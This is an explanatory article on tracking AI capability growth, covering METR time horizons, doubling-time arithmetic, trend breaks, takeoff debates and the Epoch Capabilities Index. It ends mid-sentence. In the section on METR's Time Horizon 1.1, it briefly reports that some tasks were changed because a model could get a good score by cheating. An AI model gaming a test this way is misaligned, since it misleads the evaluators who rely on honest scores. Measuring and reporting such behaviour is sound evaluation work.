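# The exponential and step-change growth of AI capabilities, and why it is hard to track over months and weeks

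## What exponential growth and step changes mean for AI capabilities

The capabilities of an AI system are the things it can do when it has suitable instructions, tools and computing budget. Researchers follow them most closely in frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. On some measures these models have improved exponentially since about 2019, meaning that their scores have multiplied by a similar factor over each fixed period instead of rising by a similar amount. Specialists still disagree about whether the growth has been smooth, whether it has sped up, and how capable the best systems were in any given month. They disagree partly because capabilities are hard to measure, and partly because people often use "exponential", "accelerating" and "sudden" interchangeably, although the words describe different shapes of curve.

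### How companies make and release a model

Developers train a frontier model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful answers or actions. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. Developers then test the model, often as an agent, which is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. After testing, they may release the model to the public or keep it private.

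AI companies keep some trained models unreleased, at least for a while. On 5 December 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 pointed to three such models from Anthropic in charts that Kaplan had just published (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The models dated from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. A similar chart from OpenAI included one unreleased model from November. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies. Public information about AI capabilities therefore lags behind what the companies know, and outsiders can only guess by how much.

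### The arithmetic of doubling

The best-known growth figures come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. If a quantity H starts at H0 and doubles every D months, then after t months

H(t) = H0 · 2^(t/D)

D is the doubling time, and small differences in it matter a great deal. METR's original data, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recounts, gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at about 3.6 months. Setting t to a week, a month, a year and two years gives:

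| Doubling time | Growth in a week | In a month | In a year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.3% | 10% | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 3.6 months | 4.5% | 21% | 10-fold | 102-fold |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so the columns on the right diverge much faster than the ones on the left. Even rounding the doubling time has a visible effect. METR's fitted value was 196 days, which it describes as seven months but is closer to six and a half. Growth per year is 3.6-fold with a doubling time of 196 days and 3.3-fold with seven months. Over five years, that becomes roughly 640-fold and 380-fold.

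The 4.5% growth in the weekly column is far faster than most technologies improve, but a test would have to be very precise to detect it from one week to the next.

The seven-month doubling is in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) concludes from it that within six years AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable as today. Six years of doubling at that rate does give a factor of about 1,250 (2^(72/7)), but that factor applies to task length, and capability has no agreed unit. As the essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues, a benchmark score can show that one model is better than another without showing how many times better.

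Exponential growth also looks different depending on how it is charted. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, each doubling adds as much as the entire previous total, so on a chart with a linear scale the early history looks nearly flat and the latest stretch rises steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about two seconds for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and about three hours for GPT-5, from 2025, a 5,400-fold range. On a chart ten centimetres tall with GPT-5 at the top, GPT-2 would sit a fiftieth of a millimetre above the axis. The bend where the curve seems to take off doesn't mark an event, since it would move later if the chart included another year of growth.

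A logarithmic scale removes the illusion by giving equal height to equal multiplications. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H0 + t/D

which is a straight line with slope 1/D. The distance from GPT-2 to GPT-5 becomes about 12.4 doublings, each taking up the same height on the page. A steeper line means faster growth, and a line that curves upward means that the growth rate itself is rising.

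### Trend breaks and step changes

On a logarithmic chart, steady exponential growth is a straight line, however steep. A trend break is a lasting change in the slope. A step change is a jump to a level well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date, after which growth may continue at the old rate.

METR's data may contain a trend break. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox sees two trend lines in the data, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to about 3.5 at some point in 2024. Fox suggests this happened because of the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which developers trained to work through a problem step by step. *METR Time Horizons* describes the same change as a move from about threefold to about tenfold growth a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share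 of computing budgets. METR's figure for November 2026 does not show that slowdown yet.

Trend breaks are hard to detect early. Suppose the doubling time suddenly drops from 7 months to 3.6. The new curve pulls away from the old one by 1/3.6 − 1/7, or about 0.135 doublings a month. After one month the level is only 10% above the old trend, and it takes more than seven months to reach double. If measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, it could be unclear for most of a year whether the trend had changed. Short records make breaks even harder to detect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several measures for a break, but for one of them it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which left little statistical power to find a break.

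A step change happens all at once, so it is easier to notice but no easier to identify. One unusually high score could reflect a step change, the start of a steeper trend, or a measurement error, and only results from later models can show which.

### Why releases look like a staircase

Even smooth progress looks like a series of steps to the public, which sees it only when models are released. Suppose the time horizon of a company's best internal model grows exponentially, doubling every 3.6 months, and the company releases its best model every six months. Each release will have about 3.2 times the time horizon of the one before, and the public level will not change between releases.

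Gaps in testing add to the effect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, but METR warns that it may not measure a model until some time after its release, or may skip it entirely. A flat stretch followed by a leap can therefore result from which models the evaluators had time to test.

The right comparison for a new model is therefore the level that the trend predicted for its release date. Comparing it only with its predecessor mixes up the jump with the length of the wait. The excess over the trend can then be turned into time:

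jump = D · log₂(observed level ÷ predicted level)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a tripling takes 5.7 months. A model that triples the last model's level is therefore roughly on schedule if it arrives six months later, and about 4.3 months early if it arrives after six weeks. How early a model is also depends on the doubling time assumed. A model at four times the predicted level is 14 months early if the doubling time is seven months, but only about seven months early if it is 3.6 months.

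### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI development, applied this kind of measure to older technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) defines a discontinuity by how many years early some progress arrived. In its worked example, which uses a linear trend, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at that rate. Since five years have passed, the discontinuity is 95 years.

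AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. It counted jumps of at least ten years, called those of a hundred years or more "large", and called a jump "robust" if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump. Twelve (32%) contained a jump that was both large and robust, and only ten events produced all of these. These rates are a loose upper bound, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

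Nuclear weapons are the most extreme well-known jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, before the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. The size of other jumps depends heavily on the curve one assumes for earlier progress. The SS Great Eastern, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if one assumes that ship size was growing linearly or exponentially. It was only 11 or 13 years ahead if one assumes the hyperbola that warship sizes seemed to be following, which steepens towards a vertical line.

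Some jumps resulted from gradual progress. Aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range after 1903, but none could set a transatlantic speed record until one could cross the ocean without stopping. When one did in 1919, the record jumped to about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace points out that someone watching the separate trends could plausibly have predicted a similar jump when long-range missiles arrived in 1957.

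Jumps and changes in growth rate also tended to occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. The superconductor that researchers found in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the temperature trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress.

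The two AI trends in the study, image recognition and chess, had no jump equal to ten or more years of progress. In a separate discussion of chess, AI Impacts describes a 2007 jump equal to a bit over five years. The lack of ten-year jumps is weak evidence about AI today, partly because the study covered only two AI trends and partly because a ten-year threshold suits slow-moving technologies. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, ten years of progress is a factor of about ten billion. A model could be a full year ahead of trend, with ten times the expected time horizon, and still not count as a jump under the study's method.

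### Gradual or abrupt

Long before these measurements existed, people argued about whether AI would transform the world gradually or all at once. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a change like the Industrial Revolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected a much more sudden one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up the gradual side.

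Christiano proposed calling a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and would have nearly as large an effect, so somebody will build it first and the effects will mount up in stages. He accepts that nuclear weapons are a large exception to this pattern. AI Impacts checked the pattern against estimates of past world output and found only two periods, both before 3000 BC, in which output seems to have doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. That favours Christiano's view, though estimates of output that far back are very rough.

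Yudkowsky grants that the underlying technology may improve in small increments but denies that its effects must do the same. In a nuclear pile, for instance, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If the multiplication factor is 0.999, the reaction dies away, and if it is 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it. His main example is humans and chimpanzees, whose achievements differ far more than their brains do. Christiano answers that evolution never selected for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he expects usefulness to climb more steadily. Yudkowsky still takes the example as proof that a small change in design can open up a very wide range of abilities.

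A straight line on METR's chart does not settle which of these views is right, because it tracks performance on tasks and the views differ mainly about consequences. Gradual change can still be fast. In a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) treats the speed of capability gain as one of the main points on which experts differ. It recommends monitoring that can detect sudden jumps as well as extrapolate trends, and warns that if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions.

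## The length of tasks AI can finish

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share screenshots of METR's time-horizon chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Whether the chart supports that conclusion depends on how METR makes it. Nobody can observe a time horizon directly, so METR estimates it from how long people take to do a set of tasks and how often models succeed at them.

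### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with a set of 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 take between one minute and about 30 hours and come from HCAST, a collection that covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every answer. METR keeps most of the tasks secret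 so that AI developers are less likely to train models on them, by accident or on purpose.

METR then times skilled people on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The people knew the relevant field but not the particular project, so they were more like newly hired contractors than experienced employees. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For tasks with too few successful attempts, METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29% in the later, 228-task version.

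Each AI model, set up as an agent, gets the same instructions as the people did and attempts each task several times without help. METR records how often the agent succeeds and ignores how long it takes. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people four hours in minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work. In January 2026, METR published a note to correct this and other common misinterpretations.

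The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes skilled people time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, because a model that solves one of them will probably solve the others.

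Suppose that a model has a horizon of four hours and that β is 0.7. For a one-hour task, log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2, so p = 1/(1 + exp(−1.4)), or about 80%. The same calculation gives:

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

When β is close to 0.7, the odds of success are roughly h divided by t. That makes them four to one for the one-hour task and one to two for the eight-hour task.

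The choice of 50% makes a large difference to the headline figure. To find the task length at which a model succeeds with some other probability q, one can rearrange the formula:

t = h · 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/β)

In the example, the 80% horizon is one hour, and the 99% horizon is about two and a half minutes if the curve is accurate at such high success rates. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The two horizons had grown at similar rates, as expected from the formula when β is about the same for every model.

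METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope gives the doubling time.

### The estimates from March 2025 to May 2026

Kwa and colleagues published their first results in March 2025, for 13 models released since 2019. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The researchers attributed the improvement since 2019 mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use. If the seven-month doubling continued, horizons would reach a month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Even if all the measured horizons were ten times too long, that date would be only 3.3 doublings later, a little under two years.

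Growth was faster than this in the following months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated in August 2025 that horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. There had been reasonable arguments for expecting a much longer horizon by that summer, perhaps eight hours. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, had a horizon of 138 minutes.

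In January 2026 METR issued Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or a model could get a good score by cheating. The set grew to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the doubling times changed as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets where METR gave them:

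| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole period stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. Growth since 2023 looked distinctly faster on the new tasks, although the models were the same. The estimated horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two sets of tasks measure slightly different trends.

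METR also switched to different software for running the tests. On the original tasks, the switch alone raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered the estimate for GPT-4o from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. These differences are well within the margins of error, and METR attributes most of the changes between versions to the tasks and to chance. But a reader who saw only the two Claude Sonnet 4.5 figures could easily mistake the difference for several weeks of progress.

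The additional long tasks narrowed the uncertainty for the best models. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the longest at the time, went from 289 minutes with an upper bound of about 21 hours to 320 minutes with an upper bound of about 12 hours. Within weeks, a stronger model had widened the uncertainty again. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which left few failures for estimating its limit.

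In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March that seemed much too low. Yet the new estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was compatible with the existing trend. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and a doubling time of 131 days predicts a horizon of about eight hours for it, well inside the estimate's interval. The 12-hour estimate could have reflected a jump, a faster trend or an error, and METR could not tell which from its tasks.

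METR added models to this version of the chart until May 2026, ending with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. To extend the chart, METR needed longer tasks, which are expensive to build.

### The update of November 2026

METR's results, published on 20 November 2026, cover both longer tasks and tasks without a clear right answer. Kinniment and colleagues report that the doubling time is 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

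The seven-month trend would have taken horizons from about an hour in March 2025 to about seven hours by November 2026, so growth has clearly been faster than the trend. It is less clear whether growth sped up during 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between January's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The new figure confirms the faster growth that METR had already measured but shows no further acceleration.

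The headline horizons give different growth rates depending on which ones are compared. The rise from one hour to 27 hours is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 27 hours is 1.2 doublings in about nine months, or one every eight months, which would look like a sharp slowdown. But the 12-hour and 27-hour estimates come from different sets of tasks, and the February estimate could have been wrong by a factor of two or more. Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours, which seemed obsolete by March, ended up close to the November figure of 27 hours.

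Results were more mixed on the tasks without a clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

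These weaknesses fit what researchers know about training. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check an answer quickly, as it can in much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to judgements such as which research direction to pursue, because the results may take months to appear and people may still disagree about whether the choice was good. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would choose what to work on.

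Models are improving at judgement too. METR describes newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" in designing tests, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can just meet the bar without being one that METR's researchers would want to use. These ratings don't provide a doubling time, because nobody knows how many times better "borderline above" is than "clearly below". Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that can't be checked easily. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often been sceptical of AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and said that much more work of this kind is needed.

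### Whether growth is levelling off

Exponential growth and an S-shaped curve look much the same until the S begins to bend. In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported levelling off about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 leading models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, and fitted the curve

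h(d) = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling that horizons approach, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. Such a curve rises fastest at its turning point, when it has reached half its ceiling, and then gradually flattens. Kwa and colleagues had tried a similar curve and found a turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one that had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

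Their curve also had a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 compared with 340, but the difference has little to do with the shape of progress. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizons in minutes. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of two seconds is out by a factor of 30, but by less than a minute, which adds almost nothing to an error measured in minutes. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and very little on the years of exponential growth before them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable, and that they tested their curve on the same few models they had used to fit it.

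Later models have ruled out this curve. METR originally estimated 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July. The fitted curve must therefore have been at roughly 100 minutes in early June, with a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. METR's January update put Opus 4.5 above five hours. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and 27 hours is about eight times the ceiling. Changes to the tasks are too small to explain this gap.

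Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model that is harder to rule out. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for the reasoning that developers add in later training. They estimated the turning points at 21 November 2024 for basic abilities and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. They proved that a product of several such curves, with turning points spread out over time, grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate, and flattens after the last turning point. If AI progress follows this model, exponential growth lasts only while new techniques keep replacing those that have stopped producing gains.

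METR's November figure shows no sign of the second bend. But it came only five months after the estimated turning point, and a doubling time fitted over a longer period would be slow to reflect a recent change. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts were.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

*How to game the METR plot* raises a more basic objection, that the straight line may come almost automatically from the method. It argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. METR also mostly adds models it expects to advance the frontier, and developers are trying to make their models better at this kind of task.

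This is partly true. If METR's tasks were spread evenly over the 17 or so doublings between one second and 30 hours, each doubling of the horizon would mean solving roughly another 6% of them. A steady rise in the percentage solved would then appear as exponential growth in the horizon. But the method doesn't make that percentage rise steadily. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the exponential trend is an empirical finding. If progress had stopped in 2025, the same method would have produced a flat line from then on.

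Nguyen and Fithian instead question the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 they tested it on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. They let f rise or stay level but not fall, and used the same f for every model.

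The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a typical 30-minute task is barely harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check that the extra flexibility was worthwhile, they repeatedly fitted both their version and the standard one to four fifths of the data and predicted the rest. Their version predicted success and failure better.

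GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in February 2025. Between those dates, leading models crossed the flat stretch, so part of the rapid growth in horizons required only modest gains in ability. Growth since then has been above 30 minutes, where every doubling seems about equally hard. If horizons have kept doubling at the same rate or faster, underlying ability has probably been improving faster since early 2025 than before.

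Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They recommend reading time horizons alongside a plot of task difficulty against human time, particularly as benchmarks add longer tasks. Their data can't show whether that plot has another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take people several days.

### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats the length of each task as an exact number, even when it comes from a handful of attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results in November 2026 with this uncertainty included, and the intervals around the horizons widened by 14%. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes tasks that many people fail look shorter than they are and gives models too little credit for solving them. Taking account of those attempts raised the horizons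 by 28–47%.

A systematic error could matter more. If METR's timings were all too long or too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a horizon measured at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Doubling times, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same constant. This moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. Two analysts whose horizons differ by a factor of 2.3 could therefore agree on a doubling time of 3.6 months but disagree by 4.3 months about when AI reached a given level.

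An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope as well. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, which the available data can't rule out. If those people finished sooner than the people who did the easier tasks would have, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating the rate of growth. Expert guesses carry a similar risk, because in Time Horizon 1.1 METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If experts consistently guess too high or too low for long tasks, the error distorts the horizons of the newest models and barely affects those of older ones.

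### Artificial tasks and real work

Even an exact time horizon would apply only to tasks like METR's. These tasks have complete instructions and automatic scoring, and they need much less background knowledge than most tasks in the middle of a larger project. Kwa and colleagues tried three ways to find out how much these differences matter.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task or whether resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The paper also applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems with its own time estimates. The length of tasks models could finish again grew exponentially, with a shorter doubling time, possibly because those estimates are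 too low for the easier problems.

The third check tested models on real fixes that METR needed in its own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these fixes as the engineers who maintained the code. The models performed about as well as their horizons predicted when the contractors' times were used as the task lengths. A task that takes a contractor an hour might therefore take an experienced employee only 3 to 12 minutes. If horizons double every 3.6 months, using the employees' times instead of the contractors' makes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon 8 to 15 months later.

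Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks, and that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are more than 30 times as long as the ones OpenAI and Google find in their own work. Differences like the one between contractors and maintainers could account for some of that gap. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which those differences could not explain. If so, progress is faster on METR's tasks than on useful work. The messiness check found no such difference in the rate of progress, but it was done when the best horizon was under an hour. Kwa and colleagues did not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

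Models can also do better than their horizons suggest. Cotra notes that by early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had adapted a very large game to run on a different system. Each project would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than one would expect of models with measured horizons of hours. All of these projects had very precise specifications of what the finished program should do.

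## Combined benchmark scores and signs of acceleration

Besides METR's tasks, researchers can use results from many other benchmarks, but most benchmarks stay useful for only a few years. Early models score close to zero on the hard ones, and recent models score so close to 100% on the easy ones that researchers can no longer use the results to tell them apart, which is called saturation. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score.

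### How the ECI puts benchmarks on one scale

The ECI uses a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR's formula has the same form, with the logarithm of the model's time horizon as the capability and the logarithm of the time humans take on a task as the difficulty. This approach is called item response theory, and modern IQ tests also use it.

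Suppose that an older model has taken an easy benchmark and a hard one, and a newer model has taken only the hard one:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 88% | 27% |
| Newer model | no result | 73% |

If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and both slopes are 1, then the older model's 88% on that benchmark means that C − D is 2, so its capability is 2. Its 27% on the hard benchmark means that C − D is −1, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. The newer model's 73% on the hard benchmark puts its capability one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The models are two units apart, and the formula predicts that the newer one would score 98% on the easy benchmark, which it never took.

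If the hard benchmark instead has a slope of 2, the same scores put its difficulty at 2.5 and the newer model's capability at 3, so the models are only one unit apart. The three scores in the table fit either slope. Testing the newer model on the easy benchmark could distinguish them, because the model should get 98% with the original slope and 95% with a slope of 2. The estimated size of the advance would then depend on a three-point difference on a test that the newer model has nearly saturated.

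Epoch AI has far more data than this and estimates every C, D and α together. But as Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability*, it has only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has results on fewer than half of the benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. An earlier version of the scale gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, so percentage differences between models' scores are meaningless.

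The index's margins of error can be as wide as several months of progress. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which led the index at the end of 2025, scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. It scored 24 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 17 months earlier. At that pace, the interval covers about five months of progress.

### The acceleration of 2024

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. The acceleration began in April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

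In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration more strictly, using four measures and eight possible curves. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months of results, then added another data point and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a complicated curve that fits the past well but predicts badly.

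Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these measures best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply, so there seems to have been both a step change and a trend break in 2024. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

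A single straight line was the best fit for the fourth measure, the coding benchmark WeirdML. Its record may be too short to show a break in the trend. Its conditions are also unusual, since models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working that way.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, fields that AI companies have deliberately targeted and where software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. WeirdML showed no clear acceleration even though software can check its answers too, so gains may also depend on how closely a test resembles the conditions in which developers train their models.

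Better algorithms explain part of the growth in ECI scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means a developer needs only a sixth of the computing power to reach the same level one year later. But a constant sixfold gain would produce a steady trend. If scores began rising faster, then either algorithms started improving faster, computing power started growing faster, or developers found a new way to turn computing power into higher scores, as they did with reasoning models.

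### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes, describes the AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal and public results overlap little, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a two-piece line to the scores over time and compares the slopes of the pieces.

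On 5 November 2026 METR published an investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the company's records of their scores. METR could place these models on the same timeline as released ones by using the day most employees got access to them.

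Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than the team's, because theirs covered only well-specified tasks.

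The main published evidence is the growth of AECI scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier period:

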